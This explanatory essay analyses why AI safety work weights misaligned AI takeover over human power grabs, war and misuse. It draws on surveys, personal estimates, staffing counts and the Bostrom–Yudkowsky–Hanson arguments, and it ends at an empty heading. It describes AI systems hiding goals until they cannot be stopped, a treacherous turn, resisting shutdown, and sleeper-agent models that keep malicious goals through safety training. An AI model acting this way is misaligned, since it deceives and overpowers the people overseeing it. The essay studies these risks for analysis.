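# Why the AI safety community puts most weight on misaligned takeover: probability, founding ideas, neglectedness and skills

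## Kinds of AI catastrophe and what it means to weight them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophes in which advanced AI kills much of humanity or leaves people permanently unable to shape their future. Those who work on this part broadly agree that a catastrophe could happen in several ways. AI systems might take power against human wishes. A politician or company head might use obedient AI systems to take power. Terrorists might use AI to design a weapon, or the race to build advanced AI might lead two states into war. Yet the field has put most of its research and writing into the first of these possibilities, and comparatively little into the rest.

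The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders and advisers. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, or to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 people for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), at organisations that included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. The community also includes safety teams at the AI companies. Its boundaries are vague, and estimates of its size range from about 1,100 people to a few thousand.

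*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit in this community, illustrates the imbalance. It ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as "nearly tied" at the top. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and control (safeguards in case alignment fails). It puts the number directly focused on AI-enabled concentration of power in the tens, and it placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list only in June 2025, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025).

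These counts are rough, because the figure of 1,000 rests on an estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, and policy work often bears on several risks at once. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts the number working on that problem at "a few dozen people", with fewer full time, so the technical safety staff alone would outnumber them by roughly ten to one or more. It also reports only one public grant round for power concentration as of September 2025, worth $4 million.

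80,000 Hours multiplies a problem's scale by how neglected and how solvable it is, so a problem ranks higher when fewer people work on it. Someone could think a takeover by AI is several times more likely than a takeover by humans and still rank the two as "nearly tied". So we can't conclude from the head counts alone that anyone's effort is out of line with their beliefs.

### The routes

In a *misaligned takeover*, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity in pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* illustrates this with a company that develops a system able to do roughly human-level work and runs hundreds of millions of copies of it. The original has hidden goals of its own, and every copy shares them. The copies behave well while they earn money, do research and come to make up much of the workforce. They move against humans only once they have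 an overwhelming advantage, for instance because nobody can switch them off without wrecking the economy.

In a *human power grab*, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize power illegitimately. If they seize a state, this is called an *AI-enabled coup*. Coups today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. If an army trained its robots and drones to obey the head of state instead of the law, a president who had lost an election could order them to occupy the capital, with few humans left in the chain of command to refuse.

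*Power concentration* is the wider outcome in which very few people make all the important decisions. It can result from a power grab or from gradual economic and political change. 80,000 Hours imagines a firm, Apex AI, that gains an early lead in automating AI research. In this scenario, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. By 2035, systems from Apex and one other company draft most official proposals, evaluate the options and filter what decision-makers read, so the executives don't need to seize control outright, though they could.

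*Misuse* is any deliberate harmful use of AI by people. It includes power grabs and attacks with mass-casualty weapons. The standard example of such an attack is a cult using a chatbot to help make a pandemic virus. *AI-driven war* is war between humans that developments in AI cause or make far more destructive. For example, Russia might come to believe that AI is about to put the United States permanently ahead, and attack first.

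An AI catastrophe could also happen without any AI system plotting it. In gradual disempowerment, each system does what its user intends, but economic and military competition pushes people out of one decision after another until the economy no longer serves human interests. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an overt takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up past some threshold, and argues that the usual discussion often neglects the accumulative kind.

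Authors define these categories differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* sorts catastrophes by whether human decisions or autonomous AI systems bring them about, so an extinction-level war fought with obedient AI counts as misuse. In their survey, Clarke and colleagues gave war its own option and told respondents not to count such wars as misuse. They had no separate option for power grabs, so a respondent who feared a dictator with an AI army had to enter it under misuse or "other scenarios".

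### Where the routes run together

The hardest case to classify is an AI system secretly loyal to its maker. Davidson's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a summary of a longer report, ends with a fictional story about one. Dr. Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system, and each generation passes it on to the next without outside testers detecting it. Eventually the military deploys drones and tanks with the same loyalty, and Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

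A general watching this would struggle to tell the robots from misaligned ones, because they passed their tests and had a hidden aim all along. By the definitions above, the event is still a human power grab, because the AI does what a person built it to do. But the evidence for the two routes overlaps. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic gave models simple malicious goals and found that the models could keep them through safety training while appearing harmless. 80,000 Hours cites these "sleeper agents" among its reasons to worry about takeover, and Davidson cites them as a proof of concept for secret loyalties.

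Careless deployment can also make a catastrophe hard to classify. A government that fears a rival might put an AI system in charge of its weapons before anyone has tested it properly, and the system might have goals of its own and use the weapons to take power. This would be a misaligned takeover, since nobody intended those goals. But it would also have depended on a human decision made under competitive pressure, so an arms-control specialist could reasonably regard it as a failure of arms control.

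In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that grew out of his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself, and what follows looks much the same whether the idea came from the human or the AI. He also sees the technical problems as similar. Finding a system that will change its behaviour at a chosen moment is much like finding a backdoor that a person planted, and monitoring AI systems needs much of the same machinery as monitoring users. On policy, he thinks the identity of the actor matters more than whether the threat is classed as misuse or misalignment. Fear of terrorists with bioweapons is a reason to keep powerful models closed, while fear of states with bioweapons might be a reason to open them, since the states will have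 the models anyway and everyone else needs them for defence. Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and he would often leave open who is in charge of it.

The technical half of this seems right, so head counts overstate the gap, because some of the work on takeover also protects against power grabs. But the overlap is only partial. An audit inside a company can catch an AI system with a hidden goal, but it protects less against the chief executive, who may be able to cancel it. Davidson accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards he recommends. Protection against that person has to come partly from outside the company, for example from government oversight, and alignment research does not produce it as a by-product.

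### Three things called weight

A claim that the field "puts most weight" on takeover can mean three things. The first two are shares.

A route's *probability share* is the fraction of total AI catastrophe risk that someone assigns to it. A person who puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance of misaligned takeover at 6% gives takeover a probability share of 60%.

The *effort share* of a kind of catastrophe is the fraction of money, staff or writing that goes to it. If 1,000 people work on alignment and control and 40 work on power concentration, alignment and control have an effort share of 96% among those two groups.

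*Expected loss* is the probability of a route multiplied by the severity of the outcome. If two routes each have a 5% chance, their probability shares are equal, but a route whose outcome is ten times as bad has ten times the expected loss.

Davidson separates how severe a catastrophe would be from how much effort goes into preventing it. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a takeover by humans would be only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, and writes that the case for working on AI-enabled coups would still be strong because so few people do.

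The share of effort a risk receives can also differ from its probability for reasons unrelated to severity. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most readers to keep it in mind for now rather than work on it directly. There are few jobs, nobody yet knows which measures work, and a clumsy campaign could prompt ambitious people to try to seize power. These reasons reduce the effort spent on the risk without making it less likely.

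### Shares and absolute probabilities

A probability share is a conditional estimate. It answers the question "given that AI causes a catastrophe, which route was it?" An absolute probability answers "how likely is this route to happen at all?" If the routes don't overlap, the two are related by

probability share of a route = probability of the route ÷ probability of any AI catastrophe.

For one person, dividing by the same total can't change which route comes first. Across people it can. Take two researchers who consider only two routes:

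| | Any AI catastrophe | Takeover: share | Takeover: absolute | Power grab: share | Power grab: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Researcher B | 40% | 30% | 12% | 70% | 28% |
| Average | 21% | 55% | 6.8% | 45% | 14.2% |

A gives takeover by far the larger share of the risk, yet B thinks takeover is more than seven times as likely as A does. Which route ranks first also depends on what is averaged. Takeover has the higher average share, but the power grab has twice the average absolute probability. Averaging shares weights both researchers' views of the routes equally, while averaging absolute probabilities gives more weight to whoever thinks catastrophe is more likely.

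Real disagreements about the total are much wider than in this example. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his 2021 report for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. Those are absolute probabilities for a single route to catastrophe, and we can't calculate that route's share of the total without matching figures for war or power grabs. Clarke and colleagues instead asked for estimates conditional on a catastrophe, so a respondent who thought catastrophe very unlikely could give the same answers as one who thought it nearly certain.

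Conditional estimates also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined one as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out in the comments that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The reply was that such cases were meant to be included, but that respondents may not have read the definition that way. Those who did had a reason to put more weight on war and less on takeover, even if they agreed with other respondents about how AI systems behave.

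### Five candidate explanations

Why, then, does takeover get so much of the attention? There are five main candidates:

- Takeover is the likeliest route to an AI catastrophe, and effort follows the odds.
- People in the field think takeover would be worse than the alternatives, so they give it more effort even at equal odds.
- The field's founding texts, by writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, began with takeover, and later researchers inherited the subject.
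- Hardly anyone was working on technical alignment, so each extra researcher could hope to achieve more there than on a crowded problem.
- The field's members had technical skills that suited alignment research better than work on coups or arms control.

The five explanations can all be true at once. For example, a computer scientist might have read Bostrom, thought takeover somewhat more likely and somewhat worse than the other routes to catastrophe, noticed that few people were working on alignment, and had the training to start. All five explanations would apply to her, and none would involve a mistake on her part.

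Only some of these reasons give an outsider grounds to doubt the field's stated probabilities. If takeover really is the most likely route to catastrophe, the probabilities are fine. Severity, neglectedness and relevant skills can each justify working on takeover without any claim about how likely it is. The influence of the founding texts is more troubling, because researchers may have kept a high estimate for takeover after the original arguments for it weakened. Neglectedness and skills can also distort the estimates, but less directly. People who spend a career on one danger may come to think it more likely than they otherwise would, and people who found the case for takeover weak may never have joined the field, so a survey of it would miss them.

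## How much weight misaligned takeover gets

The best evidence on how people in the field divide the risk among scenarios is still the survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020. They contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause, with a sixth option for everything else.

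The five scenarios were:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
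- Part 1 of the same essay: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

None of the five scenarios was rated clearly higher than the rest. Their median answers ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and their means from 15% to 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and the highest mean, at 25%.

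Scott Alexander found this surprising in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post that discussed fuller results not public at the time. He had expected war and misuse to rank higher, since people could cause a catastrophe with AI before the more speculative dangers arise. He also noticed that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried somewhat more about alignment failures. He estimated the difference from the graphs as roughly 10% versus 15%. The averages therefore depend a little on how many of each kind of researcher replied.

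### Why the total is 50%

Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers to those three, and the median total was 50%. This looks wrong at first, because three medians of at most 12.5% can't add up to more than 37.5%. But medians don't add up in the way that means do. Suppose there were only three respondents:

| | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 | Part 1 | Total |
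|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent 2 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Respondent 3 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

All three think misaligned AI causes half of the catastrophes, but they disagree about how. The median for each scenario leaves out the one person who takes it seriously, while the total includes the scenario each person considers most likely.

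The real answers partly followed this pattern. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Three means of 15% to 18% add up to between 45% and 54%, which is consistent with a median total of 50%. The match is only approximate because Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

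The 50% is too high for misaligned takeover, though, because it includes Part 1, which isn't strictly a takeover. Part 1 doesn't require AI systems to gain decisive power, and humans lose only some of their influence, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment. Without it, the two remaining means add up to between 30% and 36%, as do the means for war and misuse. So on average, these researchers thought that misaligned takeover and deliberate human action were about equally likely to be the cause.

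### How far to trust the survey

Respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picking numbers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). They also disagreed a good deal, with the middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" running from 5% to 20%.

Of the respondents, 69% also said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Some may have stopped believing in a fast takeoff, the sudden jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI that this scenario needs. But as Clarke and colleagues point out, a respondent might instead have decided that some other catastrophe would probably happen first. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, raising the share for that catastrophe would lower the share for "Superintelligence".

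All of this describes the field in 2020, two years before ChatGPT and well before anyone had written much about AI-enabled coups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Part of that increase comes from counting more organisations, but most people now in the field probably joined after Clarke and colleagues sent out their questions.

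### Later estimates that divide the risk

Since 2020 a few individuals have published their own breakdowns. The most careful is Christiano's, from 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This had three parts:

- 22% for AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build in turn.
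- 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15% for some other irreversible mistake during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy".

Takeover's share of the probability is therefore 22 ÷ 46, or about 48%. Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure and that he might give 33% one day and 66% another. He added that only the 15% was closely related to his day job.

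Takeover's share also depends on which outcomes are included in the total. If AI speeds up technology in general and some other invention then kills everyone, Christiano wouldn't call those deaths "from AI". Someone who agreed might drop the whole 9% from the total, which would raise takeover's share to 59%.

One reply to Christiano shows how much takeover's share depends on the other routes. The writer put takeover at 24%, almost the same as Christiano, but put all existential catastrophes at 31%, with misuse making up the difference, so takeover's share was 77%. The two hardly disagree about AI systems, but the writer saw the rest of the world as less fragile and thought that derailing civilisation would take active effort. The writer also set aside a third of the total probability for outcomes that fit none of the categories, so the 77% covers only the part that seemed possible to classify.

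Alexander gave a newer breakdown in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He sees a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, which adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%). This second group includes partly misaligned AI as well as abhorrent regimes, bioweapons and nuclear war. Misaligned takeover therefore accounts for at least 20 ÷ 44, or 45%, of the total risk, and its share could be much higher.

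At the other end, a LessWrong commenter replying to a sceptic about gradual disempowerment put gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy together at around 40%, and direct takeover by scheming AI at around 10% after safeguards. If these two categories don't overlap, takeover makes up about 20% of the combined risk.

| | Any AI catastrophe | Misaligned takeover | Takeover's share |
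|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | 22% | 48% |
| Reply to Christiano | 31% | 24% | 77% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | 44% | at least 20% | at least 45% |
| LessWrong commenter | about 50% | about 10% | about 20% |

These four people's numbers are evidence against the claim that everyone in the community sees takeover as nearly all of the risk. They also show that a person can be very worried about AI without thinking that takeover is the main problem. But the four chose to post their numbers, so they are not a representative sample of the field, and the last person's numbers are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

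### Famous numbers that cover one route

Some of the field's best-known estimates can't go in this table because they cover only takeover. The clearest example is Carlsmith's estimate, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), of a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised it to above 10% in May 2022.

The estimate comes from six claims, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan, outperform the best humans at important tasks and understand how power works; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) their power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans are permanently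 disempowered; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

This chain doesn't include a president using obedient robots to stage a coup, or a nuclear war over who builds advanced AI first. Carlsmith calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and adds that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other existential catastrophes. His 10% is therefore compatible with takeover making up almost any share of the total probability of AI catastrophe. If he thought that all AI catastrophes together had a 12% chance, takeover's share would be 83%, and if he thought 50%, it would be 20%. We also can't tell whether the share went up when his estimate rose from 5% to 10%, since he might have become more worried about coups and wars as well.

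In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He added that takeover is the main reason he expects mass deaths in that period. This ranks takeover above other risks, but only by deaths, and a successful coup could kill very few people.

People in the field often ask each other for their "p(doom)", meaning their probability of an AI catastrophe, but the term can mislead. Alexander gives his as 20%, which covers only the first half of his breakdown and leaves out the 24% he gives to other AI catastrophes.

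Surveys often have the opposite gap, giving a total risk without breaking it down by cause. In February 2026, for example, 59 leading figures in the field gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but nobody asked them for a breakdown.

### Where the people and money go

The most direct estimate of effort comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. In 2026 he guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into AI-enabled concentration of power in human hands. If we count only those two areas, AI safety gets between 91% and 99% of the effort. He adjusted for quality, so an experienced researcher counts for more than a beginner. The guess was informal, and he put a question mark after it. He also isn't a neutral observer, because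 he thinks the ratio is "out of whack".

Staffing is similarly weighted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents at active technical organisations and about 500 at non-technical ones. 80,000 Hours counts a "few dozen" people working on power concentration. If that means 40, the field has about 15 technical staff for each of them, or about 28 staff in total. The real ratios are probably higher, since some of the 40 work on power concentration only part time.

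Power concentration barely appears in the organisation list itself. The only category with a related name is "lock-in risk research" (lock-in means a regime or set of values becoming permanent), which contains one organisation with two people. Forethought, the research group where Davidson and MacAskill work, has eight people. Together, the two organisations make up less than 1% of the total. The true figure must be higher, because people at larger policy institutes also work on the problem, but the list gives each organisation only one category and so counts them under other topics.

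The totals are estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, followed by what the list's compiler calls an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list gives 30. Another noticed the figures for past years keep rising as new organisations turn up, and suggested the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. Correcting such undercounts would mostly widen the imbalance, because large company teams are easy to undercount and do mainly technical work.

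A more serious problem is that "AI safety" covers much more than misaligned takeover. The non-technical count includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mostly on regulating AI as it exists today. The technical count includes staff at companies that protect chatbots from hackers. If only a third of the technical staff work mainly on takeover, that leaves about 200 people, and the ratio of them to people working on power concentration falls to 5 to 1.

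Published research is ambiguous in the same way. One recent count used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The largest of the 17 safety topics were interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. None of the topics was about coups or power concentration. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception and 9 about control, so research that deals explicitly with AI systems plotting against people makes up under 2% of the safety papers. Most of the rest would help prevent takeover if it works, but it would also help with several other problems.

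These conferences are also a poor place to look for work on coups, which a political scientist would publish elsewhere. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth in technical safety papers now comes from outside the community, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of what the community chooses to work on.

Funding is harder to compare. The $4 million public grant round for power concentration is only a minimum, because 80,000 Hours says more money is available privately. Funding may also matter less than people. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI safety funders have enough money, so disputes over where grants should go are really about something else, such as a funder's reputation.

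### Comparing effort with probability

None of the published estimates gives a separate probability for human power grabs, so we can't directly compare it with the probability of misaligned takeover. But we can ask how unlikely power grabs would have to be for the ratio of the two probabilities to match the ratio of effort spent on each risk.

In the 2020 survey, respondents gave misaligned takeover in the strict sense an average share of about 33%. The matching share for power grabs would be about 3% at MacAskill's lower ratio of 10 to 1, and about 0.3% at 100 to 1. Respondents could have counted power grabs under misuse, which averaged 15% to 18%, or under "other scenarios", which averaged 25%. To match either ratio, they would have had to attribute nearly all of those two shares to terrorists, accidents and other causes.

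Christiano's numbers give a similar result. He puts takeover at 22%, so a ratio of 10 to 1 would put power grabs at about 2%, out of the 15% he gives to dystopias and other irreversible mistakes. That's possible, but surprisingly small given that "permanent dystopia" is one of his three examples for that category. The LessWrong commenter's 40% covers gradual disempowerment and loss of democracy as well as power concentration, so it would fit a ratio of 10 to 1 only if power grabs made up about 1 of those 40 percentage points.

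In these data, effort looks more skewed toward misaligned takeover than stated probability does. If half of the misuse answers in 2020 were about power grabs, the average respondent thought takeover about four times as likely as a power grab, while the effort ratio is probably above ten to one. On the narrowest count, which treats only a third of technical staff as working on takeover, the effort ratio is 5 to 1 and the gap would nearly close. The gap would widen if some of the respondents who chose "other scenarios" also had power grabs in mind. The comparison also uses beliefs from 2020 but staffing from 2025, and the people who joined in between may see the odds differently.

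## What the founding texts assumed

To judge whether the field inherited its emphasis on takeover from its founding texts, we need to know what those texts argued and how much of their argument was specific to takeover.

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the earliest of the founding texts, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed the idea in essays during the 2000s. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set it out most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014).

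The mature argument has four premises:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human level, it will improve itself to far beyond that level very quickly.
2. The first system to do this will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

If all four are true, one system's goals settle humanity's future, and its builders have to get those goals right the first time.

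### From self-improvement to fast takeoff

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

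This shows that progress could continue without people, but not that it would be fast, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Bostrom turns the question into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of competent effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, the developers and the outside world supply almost all the effort. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more than everyone else combined. From then on, each improvement also increases the effort that goes into the next one.

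How explosive this is depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that all the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence, *I*:

| If recalcitrance | The rate of improvement is | Growth is |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to *I* | constant | linear, with no explosion |
| stays the same | proportional to *I* | exponential |
| falls in proportion to 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | faster than exponential |

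Bostrom's most dramatic illustration uses falling recalcitrance. He starts with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months under constant human effort, which requires recalcitrance to fall as the system improves. He then assumes recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, while the system adds its own effort to the human effort. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. Most of that growth comes at the end, since by the same equation the system takes about 15.5 months to become ten times as capable and only about 2.5 more to reach a thousand times.

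Even this is slower than what Bostrom means by a fast takeoff, which lasts hours, days or weeks. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades. Among his reasons why takeoff could be fast are that there might already be enough computers to run huge numbers of copies as soon as the software works, and that a system that reached human level without having read the internet could then read it. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve well.

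Yudkowsky was more confident. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter he had drafted by 2006, he considered sharp jumps in intelligence the most likely outcome. He imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, ordered custom proteins by courier and had the beginnings of its own molecular manufacturing about a week later. But he didn't think he could calculate the odds precisely. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as an open problem.

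### One system that matters

A fast takeoff would matter less if several projects went through it together. Bostrom therefore asks whether one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to achieve complete world domination.

His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but the gap for more recent strategic technologies has typically been a few months to a few years. Suppose the gap is six months. If the takeoff takes three weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before the runner-up starts. If it takes ten years, both projects are in takeoff for most of that time, and neither may ever be far enough ahead to dominate.

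The result might be what Bostrom had already called a *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. He thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, so this belief didn't depend on a fast takeoff. A singleton could be good, and could prevent arms races that separate states can't stop. But if it turned bad, no other state could invade, take in refugees or set a better example, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

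### What the system would want

The first two premises leave open what the winning system does. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have no final goal except making paperclips. If this is right, we cannot count on a highly intelligent system to work out what is good and do it.

The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't by itself make bad goals likely. The argument also needs the claim that good goals are a small target which builders will probably miss. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky described an AI, trained to make humans smile, that might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces because these satisfy the goal it actually learned. In his 2008 chapter, he supports the claim by picturing all possible minds as a huge map on which humans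 occupy a tiny circle. People have no experience of minds outside the circle, so they tend to assume that an AI will share whatever they forgot to specify.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things as means to those goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making smiley faces would both need energy and materials. Each would also be more likely to succeed if nobody switched it off or changed its goal. Either could be dangerous without hating people, because it could use human bodies and farmland as materials.

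Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, because an AI that can plan may behave well until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. Engineers usually learn from small failures, but in a fast takeoff the first visible failure could leave people no chance to correct it.

### How takeoff speed changes the shares

If takeoff lasts three weeks, many other AI catastrophes have no time to happen. Gradual disempowerment takes years. A war fought with new AI weapons requires someone to build the weapons first, and a terrorist group needs time to turn a design into a virus. A slower takeoff makes all of these more likely, because many people then hold powerful AI for a long period in which no system is dominant.

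We can see how much this matters with some made-up numbers. Say that takeover accounts for 80% of catastrophe risk if there is a fast takeoff and 40% if progress is gradual. If catastrophe is equally likely in both cases, and *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, then

takeover's probability share = *p* × 80% + (1 − *p*) × 40%.

Someone might think takeover is 80% likely if takeoff is fast and 40% likely if it is slow. If she also thinks a fast takeoff is 70% likely, her overall probability of takeover is 56% + 12% = 68%. If she later lowers the probability of a fast takeoff to 20%, the total becomes 16% + 32% = 48%. Her estimate falls by 20 percentage points, although she has changed her mind only about speed.

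But Yudkowsky and Bostrom would not accept that catastrophe is equally likely in both cases, since a fast takeoff leaves no room for correcting mistakes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% with a fast takeoff and 10% with gradual progress:

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Any AI catastrophe | Misaligned takeover | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 23.6% | 76% |
| 20% | 16% | 9.6% | 60% |

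The probability of takeover now falls by more than half, but its share falls by only 16 percentage points. Fast takeoffs still cause half of all catastrophes, even though only one takeoff in five is fast. A researcher could therefore come to think fast takeoff much less likely, become much less worried about AI, and still give takeover the most weight.

The 80% may also be too high. A fast takeoff leaves no time for a war, but a war could start during the years of preparation. Governments might see the takeoff coming, and a government that expected a rival to gain permanent control of the world within weeks would have a strong reason to attack beforehand.

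### Hanson's dissent

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first two premises in 2008 in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The book version also contains posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help it make better tools, and asked what would have to be true for it to outgrow everyone else. He compared it with the team led by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which helped invent the mouse. Engelbart hoped better computer tools would help people build still better ones. His team's tools were good, but the team did not take over the economy.

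Hanson thought very fast growth might follow once people could copy human brains onto computers. But he expected it to come from many small improvements in many places, which firms would copy from each other or sell. He thought the whole world would then speed up, with no single project getting far enough ahead to rule it. He pointed out that growth sped up enormously after farming and industry began, without any one farm or factory taking over.

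Yudkowsky argued from evolution instead. Human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans control the planet and chimpanzees have no share of that control. He also thought that an AI redesigning itself was too unlike past inventions for their growth rates to be a good guide. He and Hanson therefore disagreed partly about evidence, since Hanson wanted to rely on past patterns and Yudkowsky on reasoning about the mechanism.

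Both arguments have gaps. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, notes that evolution wasn't selecting for most of the things humans are good at, such as science. If it had been, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have done these things only slightly worse than we do, and the step to humans would have looked smaller. AI developers select for useful abilities, so they may see more intermediate stages. But Hanson's history doesn't include an invention that could do research on itself, which is the case in dispute.

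*How far can AI jump*, a LessWrong post, makes the sceptical case more directly. It argues that to overtake everyone else, a group needs either one big jump or slightly faster growth for a long time. Slightly faster growth is very unlikely to last that long by chance, so it must come from something nobody else has, which is also a big jump. No past human invention has been a big enough jump to let one group overtake everyone else.

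The post is about AI helping "a small group take over the world", so its argument applies to ambitious humans as much as to AI systems. Gradual, widely shared progress would make it harder for either to rule the world. But to stage a national coup, a president with an obedient robot army needs to be stronger than the country's other institutions and doesn't need to be ahead of every other country. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the case for worrying about AI-enabled coups less than it weakens the original case for worrying about takeover.

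### The same premises make a power grab easy

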